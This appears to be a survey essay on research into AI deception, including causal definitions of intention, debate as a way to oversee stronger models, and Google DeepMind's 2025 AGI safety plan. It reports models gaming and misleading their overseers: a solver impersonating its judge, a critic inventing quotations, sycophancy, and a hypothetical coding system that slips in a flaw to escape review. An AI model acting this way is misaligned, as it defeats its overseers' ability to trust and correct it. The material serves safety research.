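Even in recent work, a probe's score can reflect wording rather than knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a "knowledge direction" for detecting deception that had an AUROC of 0.865 on one dataset. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that reflected wording, the AUROC fell to 0.349, worse than guessing. On a subset of cases with identical text, it was 0.793 and barely changed when they removed that part, so they count only the 0.793 as evidence. A probe trained with labels did about equally well on the same subset, at 0.779, but its predictions were reversed in a test about insider trading.

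## Defining intention and deception in causal models

Even a perfect probe would show only that a model's answer differs from what the model has stored. On most definitions, whether that is deception also depends on what the model was trying to achieve. DeepMind's 2021 paper on language agents left intention out of its definition of deception because it had no mathematical way to express intention. Tom Everitt, a co-author, was already working with others on the mathematics. They draw a diagram of causes and effects and ask how a system's behaviour would change if part of the diagram worked differently.

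### What a system has an incentive to control

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one node directly affects another. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. A policy is a rule that picks a decision for each thing the agent might observe. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

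In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg, all at DeepMind, used causal influence diagrams to ask which nodes an agent has an incentive to observe and which it has an incentive to control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) then defined an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has one over a node X if letting its decision influence X separately from everything else would change its expected utility under every optimal policy. The paper proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. Everitt, Ortega and Legg, still at DeepMind, wrote the paper with Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford and Eric Langlois of DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

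Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program may gain by making the user's opinions more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the utility, so the program has no incentive to cause them.

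That depends on how the developers build the model of the user. If they train it on past clicks, as is common, its predictions will partly reflect how recommendations change people, and the program will adapt to that, though the diagram looks the same either way. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues concluded that a diagram is a safe guide to incentives only when the rules governing its chance and utility nodes don't respond to changes elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues had already warned that the predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts. Kenton and Kumar, both at DeepMind, wrote the 2022 paper with Jonathan Richens and Everitt, also at DeepMind, Sebastian Farquhar at Oxford (who had begun the work at DeepMind), and Matt MacDermott at Imperial College London.

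### Several agents

Deception takes at least two parties, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended the diagrams to structural causal games, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. Its co-author Everitt was at DeepMind, and the other five authors (Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Carey, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge) were at Oxford.

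In a structural causal game, all the randomness comes from background variables, and a full list of their values is called a setting. The setting and the agents' policies together determine every other variable, so one can ask what would have happened in the same setting if an agent had acted differently. The usual solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

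The effect of a change also depends on whether the agents know about it. In one example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm can see only whether an applicant went to university. Suppose a lottery decides who goes. If the firm knows this before it sets its hiring rule, its best policy is to hire everyone, because a degree no longer indicates whether an applicant is hard-working. If it doesn't know, it keeps its old rule. Tests of intention use changes that agents know about and can adapt to.

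### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if it would be content with another policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Co-author Everitt was at Google DeepMind, and Francis Rhys Ward, MacDermott, Francesco Belardinelli and Francesca Toni were at Imperial.

In one example from this research, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

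People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and any one of these alone would not be enough. The formal definition therefore fixes a set of variables together. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from a reference set of policies it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes of the variables Y, in the settings W, if

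expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when Y is fixed, in W, at the values it would have under π,

and if no smaller Y or W would satisfy this. The last requirement excludes by-products, such as the charity's newsletter that Alice now receives.

Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. The agent's decision must also be a cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian was someone else.

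### The weak defender's bluff

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied these ideas to a small signalling game. Ismail Sahbane was at EPFL in Lausanne, and Ward and Henrik Åslund were at Imperial; none of them was at DeepMind.

A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, but its rival doesn't. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and the rival sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The rival scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

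In the equilibrium that the researchers study, the defender always defends, and the rival attacks only if it sees the defender retreat. The rival is better off not attacking a defender that defends, since nine in ten defenders are strong. With these scores, a weak defender's bluff would work whenever strong defenders were more common than weak ones. The last two rows of the table show what other policies would be worth if the rival were certain not to attack.

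| Defender's policy | Score if strong | Score if weak | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat, with no attack guaranteed | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |

Always defending is worth 2.9, compared with 2.8 for honesty. If the rival were certain not to attack, honesty would be worth 3.0, and the defender would switch to it. The defender therefore intends the rival not to attack, although strictly speaking, by Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends this only when it is weak, because a strong defender would avoid attack under the honest policy anyway.

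Whether the bluff counts as intentional depends on the reference policy. If the only alternative were always to retreat, the guarantee would raise that policy's value to just 2.1, and the bluff would not be intentional.

Sahbane and colleagues also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. When the defender is weak, the rival believes the defender is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had seen a strong defender, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one.

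One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. The weak defender meets all three conditions. It meets the third because it defends whatever its type, so it would not have acted differently had it observed that it was weak. By the behavioural test, it therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it knows its type from the start. The test does not detect knowledge that makes no difference to behaviour, and a probe would be useful for finding such knowledge.

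### A mistake, a misleading truth and a side effect

Suppose an honest defender is weak but receives a false report that it is strong. It defends, and the rival wrongly concludes that the defender is strong. The defender believes this too, since it would have retreated if the report had said "weak", so it has made a mistake but has not deceived the rival. Similarly, a language model that gives a visitor the wrong opening year for a bridge has not deceived the visitor if it would have given a different year after seeing different evidence. A model that would give the same year whatever evidence it saw does not count as believing its answer. If it also intended the visitor to act on that answer, its error would count as deception.

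A true statement can be deceptive under this definition, which doesn't require the deceiver to say anything false. Suppose a model earns a reward when visitors book a tour about life on the bridge in 1930. A visitor asks whether the bridge was open by then. The model has the opening year as 1931, but replies that engineers began work in 1928. The visitor books the tour, but wouldn't have if they had known the truth. If the booking had been guaranteed, a plain "no" would have served the model just as well, so the model intended the booking and its reply was deceptive. If the model had nothing to gain from the booking and was just adding some history, the visitor would be equally misled, but the reply wouldn't be deceptive.

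As an example of a side effect, suppose a bystander also watches the weak defender and wrongly decides that it is strong. No causal path leads through the bystander's decision to the defender's utility, so the defender deceives its rival but not the bystander, even if it could foresee both mistakes. Ward and colleagues chose this narrow sense of intention, which lawyers call direct intent. The law also recognises indirect intent, under which someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money has intended the passengers' deaths. A safety team might well want to use this broader sense for a model that misleads thousands of people as a foreseeable result of pleasing one.

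Sahbane and colleagues' short form of the definition can also be too broad, because it doesn't require the deceiver to have caused the false belief. For example, a shop assistant persuades a customer to buy an umbrella by pointing out that it is raining. The customer wrongly believes that the umbrella was made locally, and wouldn't buy it without that belief. The assistant has no idea where it was made. The assistant intended the sale, the customer has a false belief, and the assistant doesn't share it, so all three conditions hold.

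### Training the defender not to bluff

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to prevent deception. One comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Farquhar (Oxford and DeepMind), Carey (Oxford) and Everitt (DeepMind). This method trains an agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through some "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent may still change those beliefs as a side effect, but it has no incentive to.

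In the signalling game, this means ignoring the defender's influence on its rival during training, and the defender then learns the honest policy. But the method also removes any reason to inform or teach. In a second game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to another, who bets on the number. The first player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. With its influence on the other player removed from training, the first player had no reason to prefer any signal and learned nothing.

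The other method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better-scoring one only if a program finds no deception in it. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept. Each game had a single round, the other player's policy was fixed, and the program checked every possible setting, which may be impractical in larger problems.

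### What the definitions need from a language model

Applying these definitions requires knowing the causal diagram. A developer can often work it out for a recommender from the system's design, but nobody can list everything that a chatbot's answer might affect. Kenton and colleagues showed in *Discovering Agents* that if a diagram leaves out the real utility, their method will label that utility's direct causes as utilities instead. If the diagram left out ratings, for example, an assistant trained for high ratings might seem to value the user's approval for its own sake.

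Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy, without needing to know the agent's utility or inspect its beliefs. This is straightforward in a video game. One program learned to play CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin.

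With GPT-4, the researchers guaranteed the outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. But any system that fits its advice to the facts would change its answer, and they acknowledge that their behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems.

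They also report a case where the test may give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis failed to recognise his uncle, or the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

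Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural and original definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strictly higher utility. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, later found that most of the models they tested did not fully use their capabilities towards the goals they were given. (Of this team, Everitt, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Rohin Shah were from Google DeepMind.) Newer models may do better, but the result weakens the assumption that models adapt optimally. A model might intend an outcome but fail to adapt when someone guarantees it, and so carry on as before.

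It is also unclear which system to test. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A trained policy with fixed parameters generally doesn't meet this definition, but the policy together with its training process does. Language models are a borderline case because they can adapt to information in a prompt. If a model learned to flatter from ratings, the more revealing experiment might be to retrain it with high ratings guaranteed and see whether it still learns to flatter.

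Other researchers are developing better ways to work out what a model would have done in different circumstances. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that compares actions by their meaning rather than token by token, so that a change of wording alone need not count as a change of policy. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which uses "intent" to mean the user's request, deals with what an AI agent would have done, and with what result, if its user had asked for something else. Such methods could make the guarantees more precise, but they don't reveal what the model is aiming for.

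A model might also recognise the guarantee as a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with bad aims may benefit from appearing helpful. The paper therefore examines a model's internal representations along with its behaviour.

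The behavioural test of intention doesn't need a reference policy, but shielding needs an honest one. For sycophancy, the model's answers to neutral prompts might serve as that reference, as they do in consistency training. This wouldn't work for a model that gives everyone the same false answer, because its answers to neutral prompts would be false too.

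## Debate before a weaker judge

When a model gives everyone the same false answer, a second model might expose it if rewarded for doing so. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while all three were at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either of them, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge.

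### The 2018 proposal

Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Debate is a training method, so after training the system can give its opening answer without debating.

In an example from the paper, a user asks two agents where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but can judge the claim about the express service. An agent that switches to a new line of argument loses, so the debate follows one path through the possible arguments and stays short.

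The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues thought that only experiments could settle whether the claim is true.

In some mathematical cases, debate does let a weaker judge catch a false claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob, the other debater, points to it. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a particular number is prime. The judge can check that without counting any primes.

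The paper generalises this with a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can supervise any problem in PSPACE, which includes everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper calls this an analogy, since real agents don't have the unlimited computing power that the proof assumes.

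Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only the few pixels the debating agents revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Quotations as evidence in a debate

Irving later moved to DeepMind, where he led the scalable alignment team. He told Filan in 2022 that he meant GopherCite's quotes to give the judge of a debate more facts to check.

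Debate could expose quotes that are genuine but misleading. Menick and colleagues proposed letting an opponent answer with its own quotes, so that the judge can compare the passages without needing to know the research.

Irving had changed his mind about keeping the judge silent until the end, as in the 2018 design. He now thought that human judges needed to ask questions and say what they currently believed, so that a debater could correct misunderstandings. Filan worried that this would help a debater manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe anyway if the only protection against a malicious debater was its poor understanding of the judge.

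Irving also distinguished debate from eliciting latent knowledge, which concerns whether a model will explain itself honestly at all. Debate assumes that it roughly will, and is meant to make complicated reasons short enough for a person to check. He expected to need both. His team had not yet built a system that could hold long debates over several rounds.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Most early debate experiments with language models used reading comprehension questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate can help in this setting simply because the debaters quote the text. But a system far more capable than its supervisors would have other advantages over them, such as better reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

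The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced each question to a choice between the right answer and a wrong one. Three of the tasks were reading questions about an article the judge couldn't see, and a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in it. In five "closed" tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These covered college subjects, very hard science questions, logic, mathematics and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The last task asked college-level questions about images.

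Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, who argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The researchers compared debate with direct answering, where the judge model answers alone, and consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Each consultant argued for the right answer once and the wrong answer once, to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

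| Tasks | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, article hidden from the judge | more accurate | more accurate, except with Gemma 7B |
| Closed | more accurate | more accurate with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini Pro 1.0, less accurate with Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Images (Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge) | more accurate | no clear difference |

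Debate thus helped most when the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote, but even then every judge did better when it read the article itself. On the closed tasks, where the judge lacked skill rather than information, only GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when answering directly. The evidence for that gain is weak, because the p-value was 0.037 and this was one of several comparisons.

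Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline for debate to beat, because they assigned the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right exactly half the time.

They therefore also had the AI argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the image questions, so a judge who always agreed would now score well. In this "open" consultancy, judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, they were no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, and often less accurate.

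For training, catching a model's errors may matter more than the overall score. If the judge accepts whatever the model believes, training would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three, which is a bad sign for a method meant to work by narrowing a dispute step by step. Letting the judge reason before deciding tended to lower its accuracy or have no effect, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning and ignored better arguments. Judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

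All the debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer. That fits the claim that lying is harder, but developers had already trained these models to be honest, and the models may just have been bad at arguing for things they did not believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reported that models argue more persuasively for their own beliefs. A model that had learned to deceive might argue just as persuasively against its beliefs.

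### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

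In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. These differences may explain why some pairs succeeded, but five pairs are too few to confirm it. As in the 2024 study, further rounds of argument did not help.

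All these judges were language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also recruited people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and asked them about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but barely changed after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance.

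The title's claim about the human judges is stronger than these figures support. Choosing between the two statements by coin toss after the debate would have scored 50% on average, which is also higher than 41.3%. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people ending up with the correct answer, and 92 people guessing would do at least that well fairly often. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave a better final result of 65.3%.

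### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime number example, Bob could always tell which half contained the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) starts from cases where that is impossible. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones that are so difficult that neither side can find the false one. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, and even that the argument must contain a mistake, but can't show the judge where it is. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it makes lying easier than refuting the lie, the opposite of what debate requires. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI to study debates between people, described the problem in 2020 after it arose in experiments.

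*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate in which one AI writes out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other AI points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. If the debate were about a contract, a rater would need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

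The 2018 theory assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper proves that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount (polynomial in the size of the task), even against an opponent with no limit. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an impractical amount of work. But it applies only if the AI can write out an argument that people could, with enough time, check in full. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining why every part works.

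Prover-estimator debate is designed to work without a complete written argument. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a probability that looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob no longer has to find the hidden flaw, and he wins if Alice can't find a bad estimate.

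Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob suspects a mistake but can't find it. Bob might give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the conclusion is in doubt. Alice can't remove that doubt by disputing a single estimate, because each is at most one percentage point too low.

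The same arithmetic would also defeat a sound argument of 100 true steps. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. For software, Alice might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them would matter little. If no stable argument exists for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, but its protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability.

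An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three co-authors from American universities found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. Irving had left DeepMind by then. He did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the revision lists his affiliation as an organisation called Resolution. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras were still at Google DeepMind.

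The proofs show what ideal players would do, but training may not produce such players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead explores proofs that need only one AI and no opponent.

### Training models by debate

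The 2024 DeepMind study prompted models to debate but did not train them to do so. Training matters more, because a model rewarded for winning may get better at finding the truth or at fooling the judge. Early attempts at training did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using reading comprehension questions about a text the judge could not see.

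Google DeepMind published its own training experiment in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model takes the place of human raters. One of the authors, Harri Edwards, had since left the company.)

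The same model played solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If the solver won six of the eight votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results of debate. They compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the correct answers.

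| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. It made a larger difference later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a real critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability would be valuable on tasks without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

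The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. This gave the solver less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses, which may explain some of this stability, though it less obviously explains the higher peak. The figures also come from only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one on the correct answers.

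Training did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for defeating the solver, and by the end of training it hardly ever conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A program that checked quotations, like those in GopherCite and the 2024 reading tasks, would have stopped the invented quotations but not the critic's other false claims. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, though the replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

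Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. They think that training by debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit is one such restraint, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. They also describe a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

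It is unclear how much the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most effective criticisms brought no significant further gain. In DeepMind's preliminary trials, by contrast, debate with an untrained critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia's main tests used just 28 questions. Arcadia also selected from at most 20 solutions at a time, which puts much less pressure on the judge than full training does.

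DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case available. Users would receive only the solver's first answer, so the critic may lie as long as its attacks make that answer more accurate. The researchers see debate mainly as a way to stop models from being rewarded for fooling a judge, a habit that might spread to other situations, and less as special training on honesty or deception. They add that debate has to begin before a model is badly misaligned, because two debaters that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to deceive the judge.

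## Do gains in factuality reduce the risk of deception?

Google DeepMind's wider safety plan puts less weight on accuracy than the company's debate researchers do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out how the company hopes to prevent "severe harm", meaning harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity. Shah, Irpan and colleagues treat honest errors and knowing falsehoods as different risks and leave honest errors out of the plan.

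### Four sources of harm

The plan groups risks by who, if anyone, means harm, because that affects which defences will work:

- **Misuse:** a user has the system do harm that its developer did not want.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes such harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault.

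As an example of misalignment, Shah and colleagues describe a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, even though people who check them find no fault. Their examples of mistakes include advice to put glue on pizza and an AI agent that burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

Google DeepMind left mistakes out of its safety plan because it thinks ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them unlikely. Developers can keep AI away from decisions where one error would be catastrophic, check its actions before they take effect, and introduce it in stages. The most likely exceptions are military uses and research that produces a dangerous technology nobody foresaw. The plan also leaves out structural risks, such as the effect of misinformation on democracy. Much factuality research therefore addresses harms that the plan doesn't try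 to prevent.

### Where hallucinations and lies belong

By the short definitions, a hallucination is a mistake and a lie is misalignment. But "know" has a very broad meaning in these definitions. In the fuller definition, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put it into words, as long as a probe could detect it in the activations. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, a system might tell a user a joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

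This makes some hallucinations hard to classify. Kossen and colleagues' probes can estimate a model's uncertainty before it answers. If the model then makes up an answer because its training rewarded guessing, both the uncertainty and the faulty reward are intrinsic. The table applies the two definitions to a model that gives a visitor the wrong opening year for a bridge, assuming the error does some harm.

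| Why the model gives the wrong year | Short definition | Fuller definition |
|---|---|---|
| The guidebook it consults has a misprint | mistake | mistake |
| It makes up a year, though a probe could detect its uncertainty | mistake | arguably misalignment |
| It learned the wrong year from its training text | mistake | arguably misalignment |
| It agrees with the visitor's wrong guess | depends on what it knows | misalignment |
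| It hides the right year to win a booking | misalignment | misalignment |
| A tour company tells it to lie | misuse | misuse |

(Sycophancy is one of the authors' own examples of misalignment. They also acknowledge that their categories overlap.)

The fuller definition covers a problem that a test for lying would miss. Suppose developers reward an AI stock trader for profits and penalise it only when they catch it insider trading. Training might produce a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. It would pass a test that compares its statements with its beliefs, a loophole in honesty standards that Evans and colleagues identified in 2021. Shah and colleagues still count it as misaligned because the faulty reward caused its behaviour.

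### How the plan deals with deception

The authors are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. Such a system may behave well whenever it is being tested.

They illustrate this with a system that earns rewards when human reviewers accept its code. It learns the goal of getting code accepted rather than writing good code, and takes shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more permissions, it inserts a flaw that lets it avoid review altogether.

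This can happen only if the reward is flawed, the model carries an unwanted long-term goal into new situations, and the model can plan. Shah and colleagues consider flawed rewards very common and planning ability very likely to develop. They are least sure about the unwanted long-term goal, which they rate as "very unlikely to plausible".

Their main defence is oversight. If people knew everything a system knew when it produced an output, and always judged that output correctly, they could rule out misalignment. Since people can't do this unaided for a system more capable than they are, the plan relies on AI assistance, mainly debate. In one suggested experiment, models would debate the factual accuracy of information before expert judges. Under the plan, AI systems would also monitor other AI systems and refer doubtful cases to more reliable reviewers.

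Interpretability might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, or show whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. The authors thought the field was too young for either use. They cited a probe with at least 95% accuracy in conversations where a model had an incentive to lie. But they rated probing as a low-confidence method, because a probe can find a correlation that the model doesn't use.

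The plan does draw on factuality research. An AI reviewer needs to recognise when a task is beyond its ability, and the plan lists semantic entropy and Kossen and colleagues' probes among the promising ways to measure this. It also cites Sparrow as an example of training on human preferences, and uses Farquhar and colleagues' critique to explain why a consistent probe may not have found the truth. Each citation provides a method or a warning, not evidence that accurate models are less deceptive.

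### Researchers who worked on both

Several people have worked on more than one part of this research.

| Researcher | Factuality and misinformation | Honesty, deception and oversight | Author of the 2025 plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mikulik | GopherCite | 2021 paper on language agents, critique of probes | yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | GopherCite, Sparrow | 2021 paper, debate | no |
| Sebastian Farquhar | semantic entropy | critique of probes, causal models | yes |
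| Laura Weidinger | catalogue of harms, Sparrow | 2021 paper | no |
| Zachary Kenton | catalogue of harms | 2021 paper, critique of probes, causal models, debate | yes |
| Tom Everitt | | 2021 paper, causal models | yes |
| Anca Dragan | | safety team's 2024 agenda, safety framework | yes |

Mikulik is the most direct link between the factuality and safety work, having worked on quoted evidence, then on whether probes can find a model's knowledge, and then on the plan. Alex Turner, another of the plan's 30 authors, exposed shortcuts in TruthfulQA and helped develop consistency training against sycophancy. Everitt and Dragan link different parts of the safety work, but don't link it to factuality.

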